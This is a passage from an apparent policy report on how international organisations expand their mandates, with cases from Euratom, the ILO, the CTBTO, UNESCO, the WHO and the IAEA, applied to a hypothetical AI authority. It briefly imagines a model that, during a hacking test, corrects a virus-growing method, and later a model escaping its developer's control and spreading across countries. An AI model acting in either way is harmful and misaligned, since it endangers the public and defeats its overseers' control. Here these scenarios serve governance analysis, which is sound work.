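Almost every task depends on others to some degree, but this is not enough to predict which one a body will take on next, or when. Schmitter (2002), a former student of Haas who still defends the theory, conceded in *Neo-Neo-Functionalism* that in Europe these dependencies took longer to emerge than the theory's supporters had expected. Even when two tasks clearly depend on each other, two separate organisations can carry them out and exchange information.

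Governments also put up with mediocre organisations. In Schmitter's model, members that think they are getting a fair return have no reason to reconsider the arrangement, and very dissatisfied members cut it back. Spillover therefore depends on moderately dissatisfied members, which may try to improve the arrangement by giving the body new tasks or more authority.

Officials and interest groups have pushed for integration less than Haas expected. According to Schmitter, the European Commission, the executive of the European Communities, drove integration only occasionally, depending on its president and which governments supported that person. Interest groups found it hard to organise across borders. The public took notice much later than the theory implied, and then opposed integration more often than it supported it.

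In *The European Constitutional Compromise and the neofunctionalist legacy*, Moravcsik (2005) argues that international officials have rarely been decisive, that unintended spillover has rarely produced governments' preferences, and that scholars have obscured this partly by selecting favourable cases. Moravcsik's earlier work explains governments' positions by domestic interests. Schmitter had already replied to that work that firms and movements active in several countries increasingly influence those positions too. If he is right, Moravcsik's theory and neofunctionalism are more similar than they appear.

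The best-known objection to the last premise comes from Stanley Hoffmann of Harvard, who wrote *Obstinate or Obsolete?* (1966) shortly after President Charles de Gaulle withdrew French ministers from European meetings. Hoffmann granted that governments will accept uncertain bargains about economic welfare, because gains on one item can make up for losses on another. But he argued that governments prefer to rely on themselves in vital matters such as defence and foreign policy, where no gain elsewhere makes up for a loss.

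Jean Monnet, the French official behind the Coal and Steel Community, hoped that supranational bodies could take over sovereignty bit by bit, like someone eating an artichoke leaf by leaf. Hoffmann replied that "even an artichoke has a heart", and that governments would become more watchful as these bodies got closer to it. If he was right, each successful extension of a body's mandate makes the next one harder.

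Haas denied that economics and security were so distinct and predicted that Europeans would overcome the division, according to the introduction to a reissue of one of his books (Ruggie et al., 2008). Both sides of this disagreement were partly right. Most EU countries now share a currency, which is hardly a minor technical matter, but each still commands its own army.

Haas himself came to doubt the theory. In a 1968 preface to his 1958 book, he admitted that he had underestimated nationalism and leaders like de Gaulle. In *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory* (1975), he argued that governments no longer moved forward in small, predictable steps and now faced problems with connections far beyond any one region. Schmitter notes that Haas declared the theory obsolescent again in 2001.

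### The alternatives to spillover

In Schmitter's version of the theory, spillover is one of several possible outcomes. He distinguishes the range of subjects a body covers from its authority over them, and a crisis may lead governments to change either.

| Outcome | Subjects covered | Authority | Schmitter's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in both | More | More | Spill-over |
| Broader scope only | More | The same | Spill-around |
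| Stronger powers only | The same | More | Build-up |
| Retreat | Fewer | Less | Spill-back |
| Staying put | The same | The same | Encapsulation |

Governments can broaden their cooperation by setting up a separate organisation for each new subject and keeping control of them all. Schmitter considers this an easy choice, since plenty of uncontroversial subjects are available. Governments can also expand cooperation in one respect while reducing it in another. Stumpf's presentation on Schmitter's model, *The further development of Neofunctionalism*, describes a case in which officials debate a wider variety of issues but lose some of their power to decide them.

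Schmitter expects most cooperation between states to produce a self-contained service organisation that neither takes on new tasks nor changes its members. In his model, spillover becomes the most likely result only after an organisation has survived its first crises and its decisions have begun to influence politics inside the member states.

He also lists conditions that made Europe unusually favourable. All the member states were democracies, their citizens could organise freely across borders, and another organisation handled the region's external security. An AI authority that included both the United States and China would meet none of these conditions.

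### What Haas found at the International Labour Organization

In *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964), Haas applied his theory to a worldwide body, the International Labour Organization (ILO), which had been setting labour standards since 1919. It looked like a favourable case because trade unions and employers, the interest groups he expected to press for new tasks, already had votes in it alongside governments.

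The ILO developed a meaningful body of labour law and drew unions and other groups into a network that reached beyond Europe. But Haas concluded that it could not rise above the politics of its member governments. Its staff had little room to lead because workers, employers and governments had different ideologies and interests. They could agree only on what the political scientist Robert Cox called the "lowest common denominator of neutral technical services".

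When the ILO moved into technical assistance, one of the expansions Sinclair studied, it had more to do in member countries but gained no power to command them. This is closer to broader scope without more authority than to spillover. Interest groups had a formal role in the ILO, but they did not press together for a stronger organisation because they wanted different things.

Ruggie and his co-authors, who include Schmitter and Haas's son Peter, are hardly neutral about the book, but they report its disappointing findings plainly. They also think the ILO was more of a special case than Haas supposed. The book's evidence comes only from the ILO because Haas, who had planned to compare it with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, had to leave Geneva early when Peter fell ill.

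### Euratom and the common market

Europe is a better comparison. On 25 March 1957 the six members of the Coal and Steel Community signed two treaties in Rome. One created the European Economic Community (EEC) to build a common market, and the other created the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) to develop a European nuclear industry.

*A European Atomic Energy Community* (Deschamps, 1997) gives several reasons why Monnet put his hopes in Euratom. Atomic energy was entirely in the public sector, so governments would not have to negotiate with private interests. Europe needed more energy while its coal output was falling, and Monnet expected the United States to help with money and technology. He also wanted to stop West Germany from building civilian nuclear plants outside a European structure.

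France told its partners that Euratom mattered more to it than the common market, according to *The failure of Euratom*, a history by CVCE, a Luxembourg research centre on European integration. The Suez crisis of 1956 then disrupted Europe's oil supplies and made a joint energy policy look urgent. France made concessions on the common market, and Germany became more accommodating about Euratom.

Euratom therefore seemed well suited to spillover. Its work was technical and depended on experts, and every other industry needed energy. Yet it was in crisis by 1965 and stagnated from 1967 to 1969, according to *How (Not) to Build a Fast Breeder Reactor within Euratom*. It gave up on building a commercial reactor and concentrated on research, including nuclear fusion.

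The members had wanted different things from the start, as CVCE's *The causes of the failure* explains. France had a military programme and hoped its partners would help pay for a plant to separate uranium isotopes. The others had no such programme and cared more about economic returns. France also favoured reactors that used natural uranium, which it possessed, while its partners bought American reactors and the enriched uranium to run them. The United States banned any military use of that fuel.

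Money caused further disputes. Germany refused to pay Euratom's prices for nuclear material, which were well above those on the world market. Each member wanted Euratom to spend as much in its country as it had paid in, so Euratom split its research centre between four countries. Étienne Hirsch, the head of Euratom's Commission, wanted a strong central policy, but he offended de Gaulle in 1961 by approaching the United States himself, and he did not get a second term. Meanwhile, the fear of an oil shortage faded.

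Lawsuits did little to widen Euratom's powers either. The legal scholar Anne-Marie Burley and the political scientist Walter Mattli argued that European law expands when companies and citizens use it to challenge national rules, or when the Commission sues governments. *Euratom Before the Court* compares that theory with Euratom's case law and describes the organisation's legal development as "meagre".

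The EEC, by contrast, completed its customs union in 1968 and later grew into the European Union, with policies on subjects from the environment to the currency. The European Court of Justice contributed to this growth by ruling that Community law takes priority over national law. Schmitter admits that neofunctionalists paid too little attention to the Court.

Hoffmann's objection explains part of the difference, since nuclear technology was vital to French security and tariffs were not. But Germany objected to the price of nuclear material, and cheaper oil weakened the case for Euratom for reasons unrelated to defence. Countries could also buy American reactors instead of relying on Euratom, whereas no country could create a common market on its own. Governments will not extend a body's mandate to save its first task if they can get the same result elsewhere.

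Spillover may not have caused the EEC's growth, since governments may have wanted each extension for its own sake, as Moravcsik's account implies. Still, Euratom's failure is a reason not to assume that a narrow, technical mandate will grow more easily than a broad one.

### Test-ban monitoring and tsunamis

A body can also gain a new role because its existing work is useful for something else. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not yet come into force, bans all nuclear explosions. Its organisation, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect them. Seismic stations that can detect an underground explosion also detect the earthquakes that cause tsunamis.

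Roblin and Kalinowski (2015), in *Transmission of Raw Waveform Data*, trace this second use to a decision by the CTBTO's Preparatory Commission, where the states that have signed the treaty are represented. The decision followed the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 230,000 people. According to the CTBTO's *Tsunami Early Warning*, 23 warning centres in 22 countries have now signed agreements to receive the data, most recently in Peru in December 2025. The data come from 164 seismic and underwater-sound stations and can give up to three minutes' more warning than some other sources.

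The CTBTO does not issue warnings itself. UNESCO approves the national centres, and each government alerts its own population. At the signing of the Peruvian agreement, the CTBTO said it was keeping "a clear focus on our core mission".

Using the network's data for tsunamis widened the organisation's role, but this was not spillover, because the network could detect nuclear tests just as well without that use. Schmitter accepts that his theory does not explain a change in an organisation's role if there was no earlier tension over its existing work. The change was not mandate creep either, because the member states' own commission made the decision.

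Governments probably agreed easily because the new use cost them little and gave the CTBTO no new power over them. The United States has signed a tsunami agreement, although its Senate rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999.

### A cyber test that reveals skill in biology

The AI authority could face a similar situation, because general-purpose models have many skills. Suppose its treaty lets it test models only for their ability to break into computer systems. Its staff set up a simulated network for an imaginary pharmaceutical company and ask a model to break into it. The model succeeds, and along the way it reads the company's laboratory notes, finds a mistake in a method for growing a virus, and corrects it. The testers now have a record of this, although they were not looking for it.

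To examine the model's biological skills properly, testers would need the same access and much of the same equipment as they do for the first task. A second test would therefore take few extra resources. But as with the test-ban sensors, the equipment can have two uses without making the tasks depend on each other.

Ignoring the virus would not necessarily harm the authority's first task either, since its staff could still measure the model's hacking ability. Whether the task suffers depends largely on what the authority certifies. If it certifies only that the model has passed a hacking test, the certificate remains true whatever the model can do in biology. But if it certifies that the model is safe to release, the staff now have reason to think the certificate may be false. They would have to look into biology to do their original job properly, which would make the case for spillover much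 stronger.

The staff would certainly notice the result and would probably ask to follow it up. Outside pressure is harder to predict. Developers might prefer one international tester to a dozen national ones, or they might oppose any further testing. Health and defence ministries might want to keep the subject for themselves. As at the ILO, the groups involved could easily push for different outcomes.

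Governments would then have to agree to extend the authority's mandate, and the test gives them no strong reason to. If the authority can still do its cyber work, they do not have to choose between an extension and letting it fail. Knowledge of how to grow viruses also bears on biological weapons, so Hoffmann's objection applies. Governments could give biology to a separate body, or have the authority only report such findings to the developer's home government. The reporting rule would resemble the tsunami arrangement and probably be the easiest to agree on.

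But such a rule would be harder to operate than a tsunami service. The CTBTO gives every state that has signed its treaty equal access to its data, and earthquake readings are of little use to an attacker. Records of which models can help someone grow a virus, and of how testers discovered this, could be very useful to an attacker. The authority would have to decide who may see such records and how to protect them. Its lawyers could plausibly argue that it has an implied power to do so, because it cannot test general-purpose models for hacking without sometimes producing records of this kind.

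## Secretariats, powerful states and emergencies

The testers who found that a model could correct a virus-growing method would probably want to investigate further. Their ability to do so would depend on how much freedom they have from the governments that created their organisation. Scholars disagree about how officials get such freedom and what they do with it. Some treat officials as agents whom states hire and then struggle to control. Others think officials widen mandates themselves, through their expertise and professional culture. A more recent view is that officials take the initiative mainly on subjects that matter to the most powerful member. The AI authority's two most powerful members would be the United States and China, which want different things.

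### States and their agents

Principal-agent theory began in economics, where it describes relationships like the one between a company's shareholders and its manager. *Delegation under anarchy*, by Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, applies it to international organisations, with member states as the principals and the organisation as their agent. States delegate when they grant the organisation conditional authority and keep the right to take it back.

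The agent may not do what its principals want. Its staff may shirk, doing as little as they can, or move policy towards their own preferences, which Hawkins and colleagues call slippage. Mandate creep that members dislike is a form of slippage. States can limit slippage by choosing staff carefully, monitoring them and punishing them, but this takes money and effort.

Hawkins and colleagues also distinguish discretion from autonomy. States give staff discretion when they set a goal and deliberately let staff choose how to reach it. Autonomy is how far staff can act independently once states have put their controls in place. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had a lot of discretion, since they could decide which sites to visit and how to gather evidence. But they had little autonomy, because the United States and other Security Council members kept pressing them for particular results. AI inspectors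 could easily end up in the same position, choosing which data centres to visit but coming under pressure from the United States or China over what they report.

The theory's main prediction about disagreement is that states delegate less when their preferences diverge or when an organisation's voting rules do not match the real distribution of power. It is less helpful for predicting which new subjects a secretariat will take up. Hawkins and colleagues say the approach makes no particular assumptions about what principals or agents want, so anyone using it has to supply those preferences.

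### Experts and the move into bioethics

In *Rules for the World* (2004), the political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argued that the culture of bureaucracy encourages international organisations to expand. International officials, they wrote, have authority because they appear impersonal, neutral and expert. Even officials who don't want more power tend to define problems in ways that "favor or even require expanded actions" by their own organisation. For example, a health official who sincerely sees a health problem will naturally propose a health programme.

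Littoz-Monnet, in *International bureaucracies' competence creep into bioethics*, tests this idea on bioethics, the ethics of medicine and biology, which covers questions such as whether anyone may patent human genes. She points out in the Graduate Institute's interview *International Bureaucracy in Bioethics* (2020) that no UN agency had a mandate for bioethics. Yet UNESCO and later the WHO established themselves in the field.

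UNESCO's push into bioethics came from its Director-General, Federico Mayor, a biochemist. After attempts in the United States to patent the human genome, he worried that companies would commercialise it. In 1993 UNESCO set up an International Bioethics Committee of 36 experts, several of them Nobel laureates, to work out how an international text could protect the genome. Officials linked the subject to human rights, which UNESCO's constitution does mention. In 1997 UNESCO adopted a Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights, followed by declarations on genetic data in 2003 and on bioethics in general in 2005.

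According to Littoz-Monnet, the experts gave UNESCO skills that its own staff lacked, lent their prestige to its proposals, made a contested subject look technical, and connected the secretariat with national ethics committees that could support it in their own countries. But the experts were not entirely independent of the secretariat, because the Director-General selected the committee's members from states' nominations and prepared its agenda in consultation with its leadership.

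Other agencies followed. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization created its own ethics panel in 1999. In 2002 Gro Harlem Brundtland, who then led the WHO, opened a department for ethics and health, which issued guidelines on narrower matters such as organ transplants. Littoz-Monnet writes that UNESCO and the WHO often fought over turf. She also stresses that the expansion was quiet. Officials never announced that they were taking over a new field, and acted as if the work followed obviously from the global nature of the problem.

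Littoz-Monnet considers bioethics a hard case for bureaucratic expansion, because the public argues about ethics more than about technical standards. But it was easier in another respect, because UNESCO's declarations are not binding and no government had to admit an inspector or give up a weapon. States also had to approve the texts, so the members eventually consented to what had begun as mission creep. The case is good evidence that officials can put a new subject on the agenda, but weaker evidence that they can acquire power over reluctant states.

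Littoz-Monnet limits the argument in this way herself, writing in the abstract of a related article that entrepreneurial officials can succeed "in the absence of policy deadlock among states" (Littoz-Monnet (2017), in *Expert knowledge as a strategic resource*).

### What 630,500 job advertisements show

*The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* (Liu, 2026) argues that officials expand into subjects that their organisation's most powerful member cares about, often before it asks them to, because they depend on it for money, attention and recognition. When it loses interest, they pull back. Organisations facing the same global problem therefore respond differently, whereas they should respond in roughly similar ways if officials mostly followed their own professional judgement.

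Liu, a doctoral candidate at Harvard, tested this with 630,500 job postings from 234 international organisations between 2007 and 2024. Job postings describe the tasks that managers want done, including tasks that are not in the founding treaty. Liu sorted 3,106 postings by hand and used them to train a language model, which assigned the rest to 27 categories such as health, trade and AI. If a job covered three subjects, each counted for a third of it. Averaging these fractions across an organisation's postings gives the share of its new work that goes to each subject.

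By this measure, organisations do a good deal of work outside their core field. Only about 60% of the work in IAEA postings concerns energy, and the rest includes health, the environment and agriculture.

To find out what causes such shifts, Liu compared organisations before and after the negotiations that led to the 2015 Paris climate agreement, and before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the organisations being studied. For example, if climate work rose from 10% to 40% of new jobs at one group of organisations, and from 5% to 8% at organisations whose work has little to do with climate, the estimated effect would be 27 percentage points.

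Liu treated the member with the largest economy as each organisation's leading member, and judged that member's priorities mainly by whether it mentioned the subject more often in its speeches to the UN General Assembly. A separate comparison covered climate work after Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2016.

| Event | Organisations | Change in share of new work |
|---|---|---|
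| ChatGPT, 2022 | 48 whose leading member gave AI more priority | Up 23.7 points (AI and telecommunications together) |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Those whose leading member did not | No significant rise |
| Paris negotiations, 2015 | 43 whose leading member gave climate more priority | Up about 27.5 points |
| Paris negotiations, 2015 | Those whose leading member did not | No significant rise |
| US election, 2016 | 11 US-led development organisations | Down 26.14 points on climate |
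| US election, 2016 | All 38 US-led organisations | Down 8.61 points on climate, not statistically significant |

The increase after the Paris negotiations was equivalent to about 121 extra climate staff per organisation, and most of the climate jobs were at middle or senior level. The UN system's total staff grows by only about 3% a year, so much of the new work must have displaced old work. One interviewee complained that climate economists were "blocking the hiring pipeline" for traditional macroeconomists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

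Liu interviewed 14 people with experience of 11 organisations, half of them in senior or leadership posts. A former senior IMF official said the Fund's managers "always need to be relevant". A senior leader at the ILO preferred climate to labour questions because "that is where the future lies". A World Bank economist said junior staff may explore their own ideas, but managers judge those ideas by the leading member's priorities before lobbying for support. Officials sometimes misjudged those priorities or went further than the leading member wanted, and the United States complained of "mission creep" at the IMF.

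Liu tested whether governments caused the growth directly by funding it, using 342,812 records of earmarked contributions, which donors reserve for a particular purpose. Among the 90 organisations with data on both contributions and jobs, more climate money did not predict more climate jobs one, two or three years later. This supports the idea that officials moved first, although the test covered only climate, and governments have other ways to make their wishes known.

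### How far to trust the AI result

Most of the 23.7-point estimate for AI probably reflects digital work in general. Liu combined AI with telecommunications because there were too few AI jobs to analyse alone, and AI itself accounted for well under 1% of the work advertised across all organisations. A simpler test without a comparison group gave increases of 10.7 to 27.8 points, depending on which quarters it included, and the smallest increase was not statistically significant.

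The 48 organisations that expanded were also an unusual group, because nearly all were European and many were EU agencies, such as the European Banking Authority. The EU was negotiating its AI Act at the time, which gave these agencies a reason to hire digital specialists whatever their leading member thought. Liu found the same result after leaving out the European Commission, but that analysis still included the EU agencies, which work under the same laws.

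Liu judged that neither the United States nor China gave priority to the global governance of AI, although both mentioned AI in their speeches. The United States favoured decentralised regulation and a large role for companies, and China accepted global governance only through the UN. Liu's judgement was reasonable for 2022 and 2023, but it means that the study contains no example of an organisation moving into AI because the United States or China wanted it to.

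The climate comparisons have different weaknesses. The comparison group for the Paris negotiations had only four organisations, one of which deals with missing persons and another with cancer research. The size of a member's economy is also a rough guide to who leads. It makes the United States the leading member of the Asian Development Bank, although Liu describes Japan's strong influence there. It also ranks China above Canada at the Caribbean Development Bank, where a former official told Liu that Canada had kept lending to private firms off the agenda and encouraged work on gender.

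Job postings are good evidence of what managers plan, and they are less likely than annual reports to be exaggerated, because a misleading advertisement attracts the wrong applicants. But they cover only new staff and do not measure power. A bank that hires ten climate economists has more climate work, but no new right to tell governments what to do. Liu also finished collecting postings in March 2024, about sixteen months after ChatGPT appeared, which is too early to show whether the new digital work lasted.

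### Formal mandates change much less

Hooghe, Lenz and Marks's *A Theory of International Organization* (2019) provides a longer record of formal mandates, which looks very different. It covers 76 organisations from 1950 to 2010 and records which of 25 policy fields each was responsible for. It separates general-purpose organisations, whose founding texts set open-ended goals, from task-specific ones, whose texts define a particular job. The EU, with its aim of "an ever closer union", is general-purpose, while the AI authority would be task-specific.

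General-purpose organisations added an average of 6.2 policy fields between their founding and 2010, while task-specific ones added about one. The annual rates were 0.185 and 0.022, so a general-purpose organisation would take a little over five years to add a field and a task-specific one about 45 years.

Hooghe and colleagues attribute this to what the members have in common. States that share norms, for example through religion, culture or a similar kind of government, trust one another enough to sign an open-ended agreement and let it grow. States with little in common can still cooperate, but they protect themselves by defining the task narrowly. The median general-purpose organisation had 10 members, compared with 110 for the median task-specific one. A model based on shared norms and the openness of the founding text accounts for more than half of the variation in the organisations'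 policy fields over time.

These figures do not prove that a narrow text stops an organisation from growing, because founders who want growth will write an open one. The 25 fields are also so broad that some growth would not register as a new field. UNESCO's move into bioethics could easily count as more work on human rights or research, and an inspectorate could gain the right to enter many more buildings without entering a new field.

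The two datasets are compatible because they measure different things. Liu points out that the formal responsibilities of the WHO and UNESCO stayed nearly constant for decades, while the jobs they advertised changed considerably. Officials in a task-specific organisation can evidently change what they work on much more easily than they can obtain new powers. The AI authority might therefore hire biologists long before governments allowed it to inspect biology laboratories.

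### When emergency powers last

A crisis can speed up the widening of a mandate. *International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) describes how organisations such as the WHO and the Security Council have responded to large crises by stretching the limits of their authority. Governments then have to decide whether to make the new powers permanent or take them back.

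In 2003 the WHO's secretariat responded to SARS by warning travellers away from places that included Hong Kong, Beijing and Toronto. The health regulations then in force covered only three diseases, which did not include SARS, and gave the secretariat no express power to issue such warnings. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal (2022) call this an unprecedented self-assertion of executive powers. The warnings were not binding, but they hurt the economies of the places they named. Canada protested, and the WHO withdrew its warning about Toronto after about a week.

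In 2005 member states widened the WHO secretariat's mandate rather than punishing it. They adopted new International Health Regulations, which gave a legal basis to many of the powers it had improvised. The Director-General may now declare an international emergency over any dangerous outbreak, after hearing a committee of experts, even if the affected country objects. The WHO can still only recommend measures, and its temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless it renews them. But in practice governments treat its declarations as authoritative, as Kreuder-Sonnen and Hanrieder observe in *The WHO's new emergency powers* (2014).

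The secretariat first used its new power in April 2009, for swine flu, and in June it declared a pandemic. Governments bought large amounts of vaccine, but for most people the disease was milder than feared. Critics accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger and of hiding its advisers' links to drug companies. According to *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, Kreuder-Sonnen's summary of a book on the subject for E-International Relations, the backlash led to several restrictions on the WHO's authority. But states did not abolish the power, and the WHO used it again for Ebola in 2014.

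Kreuder-Sonnen attributes the different outcomes to proportionality. After a crisis, those who gained from the new powers and those who lost argue over whether to keep them. Those who gained tend to win if people still think the danger is serious, the measures seem to have worked, and the measures did not interfere too much with widely accepted rights. SARS was new and deadly, and the outbreak ended within months. In 2009 the costs were easy to see and the danger no longer looked as serious.

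The Security Council's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 counts against the alternative explanation that powerful states simply keep the powers they like. The Council began imposing general laws on all states and froze the assets of suspected terrorists without access to a court. The United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep both practices. The lawmaking survived, and in 2004 the Council extended it to weapons of mass destruction. But the sanctions on individuals violated rights that almost everyone accepts. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU's measures for carrying them out, and afterwards the Council gradually gave the suspects more protection.

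Kreuder-Sonnen's theory rests on six cases at the Security Council, the WHO and the EU, so it is more a plausible pattern than a law. Kreuder-Sonnen also judges measures partly by how the crisis turned out, which officials cannot know when they act. If the AI authority warned governments about a model and nothing bad happened, its supporters and critics would disagree about whether the warning had prevented harm or been unnecessary.

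Having emergency powers may also encourage an organisation to use them. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, in *WHO decides on the exception?*, describe an "emergency trap" in which an organisation that can declare emergencies finds it easier, and has more reason, to present further issues as security threats. They therefore stress the need for constitutional limits on such powers.

### When the United States and China disagree

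Principal-agent theory suggests that the United States and China would give the AI authority little power at first, because their preferences differ so much. Once the authority existed, though, their disagreement could protect its staff. If changing the staff's instructions required both governments to agree, either could shield a project that the other disliked. For example, if the staff began to study AI models' skill in biology and China approved, the United States might not be able to order them to stop.

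This protection would work much better for research than for inspection. A scientist can write a report on published models without a hostile government's help, but an inspector needs a visa, access to the site and usually some of that government's money. The United States could withhold all of these on its own. The authority's staff might therefore widen what they study without being able to inspect any more buildings.

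Barnett and Finnemore credit officials with more initiative, but Littoz-Monnet's condition about deadlock would often rule out expansion into the subjects on which the two powers disagree most. Officials would do better with dull, useful work such as common definitions, test methods and training for national testers. Even this might attract attention, since the quiet approach that worked at UNESCO is harder when the White House science adviser is already warning about "drift".

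Liu's account assumes a single leading member for simplicity and leaves the case of several for future research. The study's GDP rule would make the United States the AI authority's leading member. American officials still oppose global governance of AI, so the account would predict little growth. Liu also found that organisations expanded more when one country was much larger than the other leading members. With two very large countries leading it, the authority's staff would get weaker and more contradictory signals about what to work on, and would probably look for subjects that interest both governments. AI incidents are a good candidate, since the two countries have already made a narrow deal on them.

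If officials follow the preferences of the states that back them, they may also cut back work when those preferences change. The fall in climate work at US-led development organisations came within a year of an election. An AI authority that built up a biology team under one American president could lose it under the next, even if the treaty and the danger stayed the same.

An emergency could lead the two governments to cooperate for a while. Suppose a model escaped from a company's control and spread to computers in several countries, and the authority's staff advised every government to block it. By Kreuder-Sonnen's reasoning, states would be more likely to let the authority keep this new power if the advice visibly worked and was not too intrusive. But the model would probably come from an American or Chinese company, so one of the two leading members would bear much of the burden.

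A lasting power is still possible. China accepted the 2005 regulations even though the travel warnings of 2003 had hurt it. But those regulations only let the WHO recommend measures, and an order to shut down a model would need much stronger consent. The founders of the AI authority could prepare for this by letting its director issue urgent warnings that expire after a fixed period unless both the United States and China agree to extend them.

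## How nuclear and chemical inspectors gained powers

Hooghe and colleagues' figures show that organisations with one narrow task rarely gain formal powers, and governments are especially careful about who may enter their buildings. But two inspectorates did gain new powers. In the 1990s the IAEA acquired better means of finding undeclared nuclear work. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that states keep the 1993 treaty banning such weapons. In 2018 its members told its staff to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria.

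### What the IAEA could inspect before 1991

The IAEA's Statute of 1956, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" they need, but only for projects that the Agency supports and in places where the governments concerned have requested safeguards. Safeguards are the records, measurements and inspections with which the Agency checks that nuclear material does not go into weapons. A country can therefore belong to the IAEA without opening its own plants to inspectors.

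The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, created the duty to open nuclear sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Every member except the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. Each country that made these promises then signed an agreement with the IAEA, based on a 1971 model. The IAEA took on this work, now its best-known job, without changing its Statute, because the Statute already let it apply safeguards to any multilateral arrangement whose parties asked.

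The standard agreement works rather like a financial audit. The government declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors measure the material, compare their measurements with the government's records, and install seals and cameras. On routine visits they may go only to "strategic points" in declared plants. They aim to detect in time whether a government has diverted enough material for a bomb, which the Agency puts at eight kilograms for plutonium.

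The agreement also gave the Agency a right and a duty to see that safeguards covered *all* the material in a country's peaceful nuclear work. If its information was inadequate, it could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used this right to look for a secret plant. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows the IAEA's distinction between checking that a declaration is correct and checking that it is complete. Before 1991, inspectors mostly checked that declarations were correct.

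### What inspectors missed in Iraq

IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year during the 1980s, and could account for the nuclear material Iraq had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its unconventional weapons and let inspectors go anywhere. They found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope used in bombs. Iraq had done some of this work at Tuwaitha, in buildings near those the inspectors had been visiting.

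The inspectors had correctly counted the declared material, which was their job as governments then understood it. But that count gave little assurance if a country could run a second, undeclared programme nearby. The Agency could not do its original task well without also looking for what governments had left out, and this is about as close as the history of inspection comes to spillover in Haas's sense.

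### Existing rights and the Additional Protocol

The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors began with the powers the Agency already had. In February 1992 it reaffirmed that special inspections could cover undeclared sites. It also asked governments to report a new plant when they decided to build it, rather than only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. This reporting rule is called modified Code 3.1.

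North Korea soon tested the first of these. Its declared plutonium did not match the samples that inspectors took, and in February 1993 the Agency asked for a special inspection of two sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, but inspectors did not get into the sites.

The secretariat then drew up a longer list of remedies and sorted them by legal basis. In June 1995 the Board let it adopt those that existing agreements allowed. The rest went into a model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. Each state could accept or refuse the protocol.

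| What inspectors wanted | Legal basis |
|---|---|
| Swab samples in places they already visited | Existing agreements |
| Unannounced visits to agreed points in declared plants | Existing agreements |
| Wider use of published information | Existing agreements |
| Declarations about uranium mines, centrifuge factories and research that uses no nuclear material | Additional Protocol |
| Access to any building on a nuclear site, normally at 24 hours' notice | Additional Protocol |
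| Swab samples elsewhere in the country | Additional Protocol |

The Board broadly let inspectors do more in places already open to them, but they needed consent to enter new places or demand new kinds of information. A cotton cloth wiped along a wall can pick up particles that reveal how highly uranium was enriched in the room, so this new technique made an existing right of access much more powerful. An AI authority might gain power in the same way if its staff developed a better test to run in data centres they could already enter.

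Amending the Statute would not have helped. Two-thirds of the members can bind the rest to an amendment, but inspectors' rights inside a country come mainly from that country's safeguards agreement. Amendment is also slow. The members approved a larger Board in 1999, but the Statute in the 2026 briefing book still gives the old size.

More than 140 states now have the Additional Protocol in force. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, Baker (2023) considers the protocol and the standard agreement together to be the strongest widely used system for checking that countries do not acquire nuclear weapons. The protocol's weakness is that it depends on negotiated consent, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, points out. Brazil, which enriches its own uranium, has long refused to sign it. Iran signed in 2003 but never ratified it. Iran applied the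 protocol voluntarily until 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, then stopped.

### The dispute over the state-level approach

As more information came in, the secretariat changed how it decided where to send inspectors. It had treated all plants of one type alike, so a country with many reactors got many inspections, however open it was. Under the Agency's "state-level approach", analysts consider the country as a whole. They work out how its government could most easily get material for a bomb, and direct inspections accordingly.

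*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how IAEA analysts now compare what a government reports, what inspectors find, and other material such as news, scientific papers and information from other states. They reach a conclusion about each country roughly once a year. A database called the Open Source Information System collects published items twice a day, and software ranks them by likely relevance before analysts check them.

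From about 2012 Russia attacked this approach, and Argentina, Brazil and Iran shared some of its concerns. Russian diplomats complained that the secretariat had developed the concept without a decision by the Board. They thought that judging a country as a whole left too much room for politics, and that hostile intelligence services could feed the Agency false information. The approach posed little risk to Russia's own plants because Russia, as a nuclear-weapon state, chooses which of them to open to inspectors.

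When the members asked the Director General to explain, he assured them in reports in 2013 and 2014 that inspectors would stay within each country's existing agreement. The Board took note of this without approving it, and the work continued.

Under the definition used here, the state-level approach began as mandate creep, even though it gave inspectors no new right of entry. The secretariat changed how it inspected countries and asked governments for their views only afterwards, so Russia's complaint about procedure was fair. But Russia's preferred alternative was not very attractive, because a government that knows exactly what inspectors will check can hide its work elsewhere, as Iraq did.

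### Nuclear safety after Chernobyl

The Agency's work on accidents grew faster but gave it much less power over states. The Statute let it write safety standards from the start, but these bind only its own operations and those it assists, unless a government asks for them to apply more widely. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted two treaties within five months, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on helping them. The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994. Its parties report on their power plants and answer one another's questions, but they do not have to admit inspectors.

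The Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011 did not change this. Yukiya Amano, then the Director General, proposed that international experts check randomly chosen reactors, about one in ten over three years, but governments kept such visits voluntary. Switzerland later proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but in 2015 the parties adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

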